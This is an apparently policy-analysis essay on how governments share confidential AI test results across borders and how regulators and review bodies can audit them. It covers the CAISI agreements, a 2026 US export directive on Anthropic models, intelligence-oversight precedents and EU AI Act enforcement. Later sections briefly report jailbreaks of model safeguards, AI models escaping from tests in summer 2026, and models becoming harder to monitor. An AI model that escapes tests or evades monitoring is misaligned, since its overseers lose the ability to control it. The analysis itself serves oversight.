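Testers also owe confidentiality to the companies that give them access to models. In August 2024 the American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. It said it planned to give the companies feedback in collaboration with its UK counterpart. The announcement described the agreements but did not include their text, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI may give another government its results or must ask the company each time. The UK institute's terms for testing models are similarly obscure, but they must allow some disclosure, because it has published some findings.

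The best public guide to current American terms is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It describes a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to models subject to appropriate protections, including "use, and nondisclosure requirements". Like the third-party rule, these requirements cover use and disclosure, but here they protect the company. An American official may therefore need the developer's permission even to send a result to London, before anyone considers what London can do with it.

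Later that month, Anthropic made its own commitments in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised to give "designated government partners" early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant misuse or of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around those safeguards. The commitments appear under the heading of partnership with the US government and do not mention passing anything to foreign regulators.

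A developer can describe a government's test results in its own words. In the same post, Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be accurate, but a regulator in Paris would have only the company's paraphrase, without the tasks or the number of attempts. The regulator should ask Anthropic to consent to CAISI sending the underlying results. If the company refuses, the regulator should give the paraphrase little weight.

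The developer can lift this limit because its own interests are at stake. A legislature could also override it by legally requiring the tester to share, but Congress cannot impose that requirement on the British institute, or Parliament on CAISI.

### The classified threshold

The same executive order adds a limit that the developer cannot lift, because it requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create this process. The process sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models meet it. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order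 expressly creates no licensing requirement, so a developer may decline.

The order allows officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate. It does not mention foreign governments as recipients, but it does not forbid sharing with them. Nor does it specify whether the NSA will announce that a model has crossed the threshold. A foreign regulator could therefore learn that a model is "covered" without knowing how capable it had to be to qualify, or might not be told about the model at all.

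The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that classification may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. Such unannounced changes would also make comparisons over time unreliable. If three models are covered in one year and nine in the next, a foreign observer cannot tell whether models have become more dangerous or the NSA has lowered its threshold. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the US government sees models before any other country does, on criteria no outsider can inspect. It contrasts this with the EU's published legal powers.

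Some of this secrecy is arguably reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn which capabilities worry the NSA most. But guarding against these risks does not require hiding the fact that a model has crossed the threshold, which is what a foreign regulator would most need to know.

Only the American government can declassify its own material or clear it for a foreign reader. Neither a British minister nor the developer can do so, even when the material is about the developer's model. The most practical request is often for a version that leaves out the classified method but gives the conclusion and what users should do about it.

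### The export directive of June 2026

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the US government also restricted access by command. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Under export law, giving those employees access is a "deemed export", because sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the country counts as sending it abroad.

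According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, but had received only verbal evidence. It could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

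The legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

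Mayer Brown doubts that these grounds extend that far. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including those in allied states. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for its concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

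The government eased the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations approved that day as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the government ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to the letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Ending the requirement did not settle whether the department had the power to impose it.

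For those 18 days, the directive as written applied equally to British and Chinese government testers. It could also have made it harder for a regulator to get answers, because a foreign Anthropic employee who dealt with European officials would have needed a licence to use the model those officials were asking about. But the directive restricted the models and access to them, so an American official could presumably still have told a British colleague that Mythos 5 had solved a particular test. It is less clear whether the official could have shared a report containing working attack code, since American export law also controls some technical information.

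A foreign regulator cannot lift or strike down a US export control, though its government can lobby for an exemption. The Commerce Department can lift a control by granting a licence or withdrawing its letter, and a court can strike it down. Even without a formal control, the US government can influence who gets a model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

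### One test result on its way to Parliament

An invented case shows how these limits combine. CAISI tests an unreleased American model called Heron with its safeguards switched off. In seven of ten attempts, Heron breaks into a copy of a bank's payment system through a flaw in widely used software. The software's maker has already released a fix. CAISI wants to tell the UK institute.

Before CAISI sends the report abroad, it must check its promises to Heron's developer and get the developer's consent if those promises require it. If CAISI staff used the classified benchmarks, someone with authority over those benchmarks must clear the report or remove the protected parts. No licence requirement applies to Heron, but CAISI leaves out the attack code, partly to avoid an argument about export law. It then sends the rest on the condition that the institute uses the report only to protect networks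 and asks before showing it to anyone else.

The institute can now read the result, but under the third-party rule it needs CAISI's permission to forward the report to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks. When the institute asks, CAISI lets two named officials at the regulator read the report and lets the regulator tell banks to install the update without telling them about Heron.

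British financial law also limits what the regulator can disclose. Under section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator cannot disclose confidential information it received for its work about a company's affairs unless both the source and the company consent or a statutory exception applies. So even if CAISI later relaxed its condition, the regulator might still need the consent of Heron's developer. Section 348 does not cover summaries from which nobody can work out information about a particular company.

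When the Commons Treasury Committee asks what happened, the regulator can use that exception to say that it told 60 banks on 4 March to install an update and that 52 had done so by 18 March. It can also say when it received a warning, unless CAISI's condition covers the warning's existence. It cannot name Heron or give the score of seven out of ten. It should tell the committee whether anyone asked CAISI to let members read the report, and what CAISI answered. If CAISI objects to the regulator disclosing that, the committee can still examine the regulator's dealings with the banks, since those are the regulator's own acts.

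### Reading a report and using it

The two officials at the regulator have read the report, but under CAISI's condition, they may use it only to protect networks. Whether they can take a particular step depends on its purpose and on whether it would reveal the report.

| What the regulator wants to do | Does it need further consent from CAISI? |
|---|---|
| Visit the banks with the oldest payment software first | No, if the aim is to protect them and nobody mentions the report |
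| Ask all banks whether they have installed the update | No, since CAISI has already agreed to the advice |
| Ask Heron's developer about the result | Yes, because the question reveals what CAISI shared |
| Make a bank that updated late hold more capital | Yes, if the report is a reason for the decision |
| Cite the report when fining that bank | Yes, because this is both a new use and a disclosure |

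The bank in the last row would want to see the evidence against it, and in most legal systems it would have a strong claim to do so. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June, when it had to withdraw two products because of a finding that the government had not set out in writing. The company had to work out for itself which report was behind the directive. It then argued that other available models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in making that argument, and it may be wrong, but nobody can test a finding properly without knowing what it is.

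EU law now sets a similar limit for some AI products. The Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75a, the office may use information it collects through these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. For example, if it finds evidence of careless lending in an AI product's records, it cannot simply use that evidence in a banking case.

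Article 75d gives a company facing a possible penalty access, on negotiated terms, to the office's file. The company cannot see confidential information and internal documents of the office or of member states' authorities, or their correspondence with one another. The article does not mention letters from a foreign institute. The office could argue that such a letter is confidential information, but the company could reply that the legislature listed the protected authorities and left foreign ones out. These rules cover AI systems and do not settle what happens in a case about a frontier model, because the office's powers over models are separate.

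Under the same article, the limits on access do not stop the office from disclosing and using information needed to prove an infringement, so a company cannot use those limits to block the case against it. But the article does not release the office from a promise to an ally, so an office holding a decisive American test result could have to choose between losing the case and breaking that promise. The office can reduce that risk when the report arrives by asking the sender for a short statement that it may quote in a decision and show to the company. If the sender refuses, the office knows from the start that it will need other evidence to prove the point.

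## Can a review body audit what it is not allowed to read?

A review body can check much of what a government did with an ally's warning without reading the warning, but not whether officials understood it correctly. That is a serious gap, since a technical message about an AI model is easy to misunderstand.

A review body needs the ally's text to audit the content the government received, but it can audit how officials handled that content, what they decided and what happened as a result without reading the text.

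| Object of the audit | Where the evidence is | What the review body cannot tell without the ally's text |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The ally's report | Whether the warning was accurate, and how serious it was |
| Handling | Registers, distribution lists, diaries | Very little, if the register is complete |
| Decision | Minutes, options papers, ministerial approvals | Whether the decision suited the warning |
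| Result | Update rates, incident reports | Whether a better reading would have led to a better result |

Suppose an ally warns a health ministry on a Monday that a new model can break into a common hospital records system. The ministry's papers show that a duty officer read the warning that afternoon and that the minister saw it on Thursday. She wrote to the country's 50 hospitals and left the system running. Two weeks later, 41 hospitals had installed the update. An auditor can establish all this and criticise the three-day delay, but cannot judge whether a letter was enough without knowing what the warning said. A letter was far too little if the ally reported that criminals were already using the model, but sufficient if it reported one success in 50 attempts on an outdated version of the system.

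The auditor also needs the ministry's own papers, and a government may claim that the ally's conditions cover those too. *Gemeinsames Sondervotum der Fraktionen DIE LINKE. und BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN* (2017) is the opposition's dissenting report on the German inquiry into cooperation with the NSA. The two parties complain that the government withheld most files connected with the Five Eyes, including files that German agencies had written, while it consulted its allies. Some arrived too late for the committee to use when questioning the relevant witnesses. A ministry can avoid much of this by keeping the ally's words in one file and its own record of who did what in another.

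The methods available to a review body differ in how much of the ally's information they reveal. The documented cases come from intelligence and police cooperation, so they are only analogies for AI.

### Checking the log

A receipt log reveals the least, because it records when each message arrived, who read it and what they did in response, but not what the message contained. *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), by five European intelligence oversight bodies, lists what overseers look for when services exchange data: the date, the classification, the intended recipient, limits on further use and some indication of reliability. A log of AI warnings could include all of these without naming any model.

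A hypothetical ministry logs 60 partner warnings about AI models in a year. Under its rules, each warning must reach a named official within one working day, someone must record a decision within five, and nobody may use the warning outside the sender's conditions. In six cases, officials broke at least one of these rules. A parliamentary committee has no time to trace all 60 warnings through emails and diaries, so it picks 20 at random.

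The chance that the committee misses all six is easiest to work out one warning at a time. The draw leaves 40 of the 60 warnings outside the sample, so the chance that a particular mishandled warning is among them is 40/60. If it is, 39 of the other 59 warnings are also outside the sample, so the chance for the next mishandled warning is 39/59, and so on:

40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58 × 37/57 × 36/56 × 35/55 ≈ 0.077

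The committee therefore has about a 92% chance of picking at least one mishandled warning. The same calculation works for other cases.

| Mishandled warnings among the 60 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 88% |
| 6 | 68% | 92% | 99% |

Sampling is good at finding repeated mistakes but can easily miss a single one. If the ministry mishandled only one warning, the committee could check half the log and still have an even chance of missing it. The committee should therefore check every warning that the sender marked urgent and sample the rest.

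If officials had mishandled seven or more of the 60 warnings, a sample of 20 would be clean less than 5% of the time. A clean sample therefore lets the committee be fairly confident that officials mishandled fewer than seven, though it does not prove that they handled the other 40 properly.

These figures hold only if the committee draws the sample itself, from a log that the ministry can no longer edit, and inspectors recognise every mishandled warning they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one of the six drops from 92% to 67%.

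An incomplete log does more damage. Suppose officials never logged four of the six mishandled warnings. The log then has 56 entries, two of them mishandled, and a sample of 20 has a 59% chance of including at least one of them. If officials logged none of the six, the chance is zero, and the committee sees no sign of the ministry's serious problem. Such gaps are quite likely, because an official who takes a warning by phone and forgets to write it down may well forget to pass it on too.

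The five European bodies list phone calls, meetings and conferences among the exchanges that are hard to oversee. The Joint Supervisory Body, which audited data protection at the EU's police agency, Europol, had a similar difficulty with the Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme. Under that programme, the US Treasury obtains data on financial messages from Europe, and Europol must check each American request before the data leave. The auditors examined how well Europol did this. According to a summary of their first report on the blog The European Citizen (2012), the written requests were too abstract for them to verify, and Europol had also relied on information it received orally, which the auditors could not review.

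The Dutch overseer, the CTIVD, wanted services to provide personal data "exclusively in writing". *Surveillance by intelligence services* reports that the CTIVD regretted in 2016 that a draft intelligence law included no duty to record exchanges. A ministry can hardly refuse an urgent phone call about a dangerous model, but it can require the person who answers to log the call the same day.

Someone also has to use the log. After reviewing the financial tracking programme jointly with the Americans, the European Commission (2012) acknowledged that the review teams had made no checks based on log files.

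Even with a complete log, the committee cannot detect a warning that officials filed correctly but misjudged. Suppose one of the 60 warnings is CAISI's report on Heron, the invented model that, with its safeguards switched off, hacked a copy of a bank's payment system. The official who receives it assumes the safeguards on the public version will prevent such attacks, and records "no action" within the hour. Because every entry is on time, the committee could draw this warning in its sample and find nothing wrong.

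### Asking for a summary

An unclassified summary gives the committee some idea of what the warnings were about. *10 Standards for Oversight and Transparency of National Intelligence Services* (Eskens, van Daalen and van Eijk, 2016) recommends that services and their overseers provide "layered transparency", which ranges from aggregate statistics to classified details of operations. The ministry in the invented example could report that 35 of its 60 warnings concerned cyberattacks and that senders marked 12 of those as urgent. The committee could then ask why officials took no action on five of the 12.

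For a single warning, it matters who writes the summary. The official who misjudged the Heron report would probably describe it as a laboratory result of limited relevance, and the committee would have no reason to disagree. If CAISI had sent two publishable sentences with the report, including the advice to update payment software at once, "no action" would immediately look wrong to the committee. The sender also has reasons to leave things out, but less interest in protecting the official.

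Redacted documents serve a similar purpose, and the German inquiry shows how much work they can create. The opposition parties complained that the government put up to seven pages of general reasons at the front of each file and did not justify individual redactions. It even blacked out questions that committee members had asked, such as Martina Renner's question to a witness about whether a contact's metadata went into XKeyscore, a surveillance program. After Renner submitted a detailed list of such redactions, the government restored some of the text. But the opposition had only a quarter of the committee's members and staff, and could not contest every redaction this way. An early procedure for negotiating redactions with the government had already collapsed because the smaller parties could not keep up.

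Canada gives its overseer a stronger position in disputes over publication. According to the EOS Committee, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency in principle decides what it tells the public, after consulting the government. A government with strong objections can go to court, where officials at least have to defend their redactions before a judge.

An ally may also object to a summary. Europol's auditors gave the European Parliament a public summary of a later inspection, and the US authorities complained that nobody had asked them first. The US authorities then gave that complaint as their reason for keeping the full report from another EU watchdog.

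### Asking the ally

The watchdog was the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In August 2012, Europol refused to release its auditors' full report on the financial tracking programme. In June 2013, the Ombudsman received a complaint about the refusal on behalf of a member of the European Parliament.

Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman who decided the case, had a legal power to inspect the report. She needed to read it to judge whether Europol had applied its rules on public access correctly, and did not intend to publish it. Europol agreed security arrangements for the inspection and asked the US authorities for permission, which they refused. In an explanation quoted in her published decision, they said the auditors had written a classified report without American knowledge or consent and had then circulated a public summary without written authorisation.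 They feared that further sharing could damage trust between the agencies.

The American veto came from the "technical modalities", a document that the European Commission and the US authorities had agreed for implementing the programme. It barred anyone from sharing information from the US Treasury with member states or other parties without the Treasury's written authorisation. The Americans still refused after O'Reilly met the US ambassador to the EU to explain her role, and after she and Europol assured them that her staff had a legally enforceable duty of confidentiality.

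She closed the inquiry on 2 September 2014 without deciding whether Europol had been right to withhold the report. She referred the matter to the European Parliament and asked it to consider whether an agreement with a foreign government should be able to stop EU watchdogs from doing their work. She also suggested that future agreements expressly provide for scrutiny by EU control bodies.

The Commission defended the refusal. According to EUobserver, one of its officials argued in January 2015 that some of the classified data in the report belonged to the Americans, who could therefore deny access. O'Reilly told members of the Parliament that this gave the United States "a veto over the democratic oversight of EU institutions".

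Dimitris Avramopoulos, a member of the Commission, wrote to the European Ombudsman that the originator's consent was one of the most important principles in the EU's security arrangements. Her reply, *The Ombudsman's response to the Commission's letter regarding Europol's refusal* (2015), distinguished inspection from disclosure, arguing that the originator's wishes matter when someone wants to publish a document, but that an inspection by her staff released nothing to outsiders. Her argument is the better one in principle, but the technical modalities made no exception for inspections.

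O'Reilly could still audit the refusal without access to the report. She established that the Commission had accepted the veto without submitting the technical modalities to the Council or the Parliament for approval, and that the terms of those modalities allowed for later changes. She also established that an EU body had written the report, which was about the transfer of data on people in the EU.

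A review body should ask for the government's request for consent and the ally's reply, with their dates. According to the opposition parties, Germany's committee of inquiry never found out exactly what the United States had replied about the NSA's selectors. They cite a report by ZEIT ONLINE that the White House had expressed concerns but left the decision to Berlin, and that talk of an American threat to restrict cooperation was a myth. The report contradicts the account that the German government gave and the constitutional court accepted. The opposition had an interest in the newspaper's version, so it does not settle the matter. The American reply might have settled it by showing whether the United States had refused or only objected.

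### Sending in an expert

A government that will not let a committee read an ally's material may allow one trusted person to read it and report back. Germany did this in 2015 with Kurt Graulich, a former judge at the Federal Administrative Court. His public report, held in the archive of the Bundestag, sets out his mandate. On 18 June 2015 the committee resolved that an expert should read all the withheld selector lists and assess them independently. He had to determine:

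- whether German authorities had helped the Five Eyes to spy on people and companies protected by the German constitution, particularly for commercial advantage
- how far the cooperation had involved political espionage against European governments and EU institutions
- how many improper selectors there were, how the BND had filtered them and, if possible, how long they had been in use
- whether the selectors had broken German law or the agreement between the two services.

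Graulich signed a contract with the government in mid-July and spent nearly four months on the work. He wrote a classified version of his report for the Chancellery, another for the committee, and a public version. The full text ran to 460 pages and the public version to 262. All three had the same structure, which Graulich thought made each understandable on its own.

Graulich examined almost 40,000 selectors that the BND had rejected, including 22,024 internet selectors aimed at government bodies in EU countries. He concluded that the NSA had seriously breached its agreement with the BND, although only a few in every thousand selectors violated it. He also found that BND staff could not make effective spot checks because they could not read the NSA's reasons for the selectors in the largest database, a problem that a log would not have shown the committee.

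Graulich's access had limits as well. The lists covered only selectors that the BND had caught, so they could not show how many improper ones it had missed. They were also incomplete, because the BND had introduced some of its databases years after the cooperation began. He informally offered to talk to the NSA about its reasons, but the agency did not accept.

The opposition's main criticism was that Graulich was not independent. Shortly before his appointment, he had told Spiegel Online that he would be loyal to his client, the federal government. He then worked in the BND's Berlin offices with three BND employees, including a lawyer and an engineer. When the committee questioned him on 5 November 2015 (Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 69. Sitzung*, 2015), he confirmed that he had taken parts of his legal assessment from BND documents. He denied that the agency had influenced him.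 Critics also thought he knew too little about digital search terms, according to the broadcaster DW.

Will (2016), in *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND*, put several of these criticisms to Graulich in an interview. He replied that the committee's majority had chosen him, and that his contract guaranteed he would be free from instructions, which everyone had respected. He said the opposition had proposed no other candidate and had come to only the first of his weekly meetings with the government. He had used BND specialists because only intelligence services understood this kind of surveillance, and nobody had suggested alternatives. He argued that the public would never have learned so much about the selectors without his appointment.

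Graulich was clearly no mouthpiece, since his report embarrassed both services, but the criticism of his working arrangements is justified. By his own account, he based his description of the technology on what the BND told him, so he had little chance of noticing anything its staff had left out. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2016), also held that his report did not satisfy the committee's right to the lists.

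A committee that wants an expert to read warnings about AI models should improve on this arrangement by choosing and paying the expert itself, with the opposition's agreement. It also has more specialists to choose from, because people outside the intelligence services test AI models for a living. Some of them have worked for the developer or institute whose findings are in question, so the committee should ask candidates about this before appointing one.

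The expert's report can also be much shorter than Graulich's. For each of the 20 sampled warnings, the committee could ask the expert whether a competent reader would have considered the ministry's response adequate. An expert who read the Heron report would answer no, and the committee would know that the ministry had misjudged a warning, but not which model it concerned. The answer depends on one person's judgement, so for the most serious cases the committee could ask two experts to read the warning separately.

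### Comparing notes with the ally's overseer

A national overseer sees only one side of an exchange. The sending country's overseer can check how a service collected the information and why the service shared it, while the receiving country's overseer can check what officials did with it. If the two could compare everything they had read, they would see the whole exchange. This would reveal more than any of the other methods, but there is no documented case of overseers doing it.

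The best-known attempt was a joint project launched in 2015 by the overseers of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland. Each investigated how its own country's services exchanged data on foreign terrorist fighters, people who had travelled abroad to join groups such as ISIS. The investigations ran roughly in parallel, each under national law. The overseers met regularly to compare methods, interpret the legal rules and combine their conclusions, but exchanged no classified information.

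In a joint statement of November 2018, five European intelligence oversight bodies said they often could not discuss things that all of them already knew, such as the contents of agreements between the services they oversaw. Information that was public in one country could be confidential in another. None of the five had an explicit legal basis for exchanging data with another overseer. They warned of an "oversight gap", which can arise when one country's overseer has no power to check its half of an exchange. For example, some overseers may examine only data about their own citizens or residents.

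The five proposed that overseers should at least be able to discuss the agreements between their services. As a further step, they suggested overseers could share information the services had already exchanged. This is a modest request, since both governments already have the information. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner welcomed the initiative and promised to contribute, according to IPCO's *Strengthening oversight* (2018).

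The project shows that overseers can coordinate their reviews without breaching secrecy, and the participants reported learning from one another's methods and building trust. But the joint statement does not identify any faulty exchange that a single overseer would have missed, so the project is weak evidence that parallel reviews find more faults than a single overseer would.

Overseers could do useful work with far less information than the five wanted to share. Suppose the invented ministry received all 60 of its warnings from the NSA, and officials logged only 54. The six missing warnings are the ones they mishandled, so sampling the log would not reveal the mishandling. The NSA has an inspector general, and American inspectors general normally have unlimited access to information, although senior officials can withhold particularly sensitive material, as the EOS Committee notes. If the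 inspector general tells the committee overseeing the ministry that the NSA sent 60 warnings that year, the committee will know that six are missing. It can then ask the ministry to find them and question the officials who usually deal with the NSA.

The two sides would have to count warnings the same way. If the NSA counts a correction as a new warning and the ministry files it with the original, the totals will differ even though nothing is missing. Matching totals can also mislead, because a duplicate entry could conceal a missing one. Monthly counts would make this less likely, and a list of reference numbers would nearly rule it out. Neither would reveal a phone call that officials in both countries failed to record.

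Disclosing even the number of warnings may require the ally's consent, because it reveals how much the ally shares. An agreement on AI warnings could settle this in advance by letting the two countries' overseers exchange counts every year. An ally would find it hard to refuse on grounds of secrecy, since its own inspector and the receiving ministry would already have the number.

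## Can the regulator obtain the same facts from the developer?

A regulator that cannot quote an ally's report can often get the same facts from the company that built the model. It treats the report as a lead and uses its own legal powers to collect evidence that the ally's conditions do not cover. Suppose CAISI tells the AI Office in confidence about its test of Heron, the invented model that broke into a copy of a bank's payment system. The office cannot cite CAISI's report in a decision, but it can cite the developer's own test records, which CAISI does not control, if it obtains them under the AI Act. An ally may forbid even the use of its report as a lead, so the office should agree on this with the ally when it accepts the report.

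### How nuclear inspectors use intelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has long experience of this method. The agency is only an analogy, because its inspectors deal with states rather than companies. Member states give it intelligence, which it must corroborate before acting. In October 2018 Yukiya Amano, then its director general, said the agency reviews such information together with everything else it holds and reaches its own assessment.

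The International Atomic Energy Agency's work on Iran shows why it matters whether a regulator can obtain the facts itself. From 2005 the United States and other countries gave the agency documents about suspected weapons research. In May 2008 the agency told its board that it had received much of this material only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. Iran called the material fabricated. The agency spent years adding interviews, satellite images and trade records of its own, and only in December 2015 did it conclude that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003.

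A later lead produced evidence much faster. In September 2018 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in a public speech that a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran was a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took swabs there in February 2019, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium at a site Iran had never declared. Iran then had to explain the agency's own samples, even if it rejected Israel's intelligence. But the inspectors arrived five months after the speech and found only traces of what had been there. The agency later concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at the site until 2018.

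Iran had accepted the inspectors' right to take samples by agreement. A regulator needs a comparable right over developers, and the EU has one.

### The EU procedure

The AI Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly intrusive powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* contain the current wording. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. The Commission's list of such risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), includes loss of control, cyber offence and biological incidents.

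If Heron is on sale in Europe, the Commission can first demand the documents that the act obliges Heron's developer to keep, along with anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. Those documents should include the developer's own safety tests. Under Article 91, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Before sending the request, the AI Office can hold informal talks with the developer, which the act calls a structured dialogue.

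If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board that represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, without having to show that earlier answers were insufficient.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission, when evaluating a model, to ask for the source code, the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can hire outside experts after reviewing their contracts with developers from at least the previous 12 months. It can also order the developer to switch off logs that would record the testers' activity. This helps protect an ally's secret, because the developer cannot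 work out from the testers' prompts which capability they suspected.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must rest on a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from the Commission's own evaluation, so CAISI's warning would not be enough. Article 93 does not set that condition for a withdrawal, although any measure must be necessary and appropriate. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if the developer appears at first sight to have broken the act.

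The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation, gives misleading information or breaks the act's other rules on these models. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

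### What the first requests produced

The Commission used Article 91 for the first time in late August 2026. A law firm's account on Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. According to the law firm, the Commission sent questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release to developers it did not name, and a separate set about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies.

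Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers. She added that the office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). These were about how the companies' models had escaped from tests that summer. The office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

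The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission had not yet evaluated a model under Article 92 or announced a corrective measure or fine.

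If KultureGeek's date is right, the companies took 18 days to answer the November questions. That is reasonable for an investigation, but far too slow for a hospital that needs to know whether to disconnect a server. A government should therefore act on an ally's urgent warning while its regulator collects evidence for later use.

The regulator also needs to check the developer's replies. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, about a third of the UK institute's technical staff in April. An open letter from three civil society organisations, summarised by Uuk, argues that the act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

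Even a truthful reply from the developer may not independently confirm what an ally said. Suppose CAISI never tested Heron and only passed on the results of the developer's own test. The AI Office then demands the developer's records and finds the same score of seven out of ten. The office now has evidence it can use in a decision, but both scores come from the same test. If the developer made a mistake in that test, both records would contain it, and the office would have to run Heron itself to find out.

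### Models that are not on the market

These powers cover companies that place models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. They may not cover the models a regulator most wants to ask about, because an ally's warning often concerns a model that is not yet on the market.

The escapes of summer 2026 raised this problem because they happened during tests. Lawyers dispute whether the act applied, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* conceded that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but said they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on the software platform Hugging Face. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي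 الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Commission has a reasonable argument because Article 55 obliges developers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks of developing them. A company that sells such a model in Europe could breach that duty by testing carelessly. The argument is weaker for a model that the company has never offered for sale, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before release. No court has ruled on the question.

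Purely internal use leaves another gap. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own product. Purely internal use is exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk. If engineers in a Dublin office use an unreleased frontier model in their daily work, the Commission could therefore argue that the act applies. Its case would be much weaker if the developer used the model only in San Francisco.

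A developer that does not need European customers can also ignore questions from European regulators. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that faced investigations in 13 jurisdictions. Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model. A regulator can at least test a downloadable model without asking its developer, but it cannot do that with an unreleased American model.

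*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) proposes that Canada and the EU use their Montreal summit to jointly demand visibility into unreleased models. Developers may use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. Bello also points to a call by Finland and Norway for an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission backed the call. But Bello argues that governments cannot act together on a threshold if they have not defined it and do not know that a model has crossed it.

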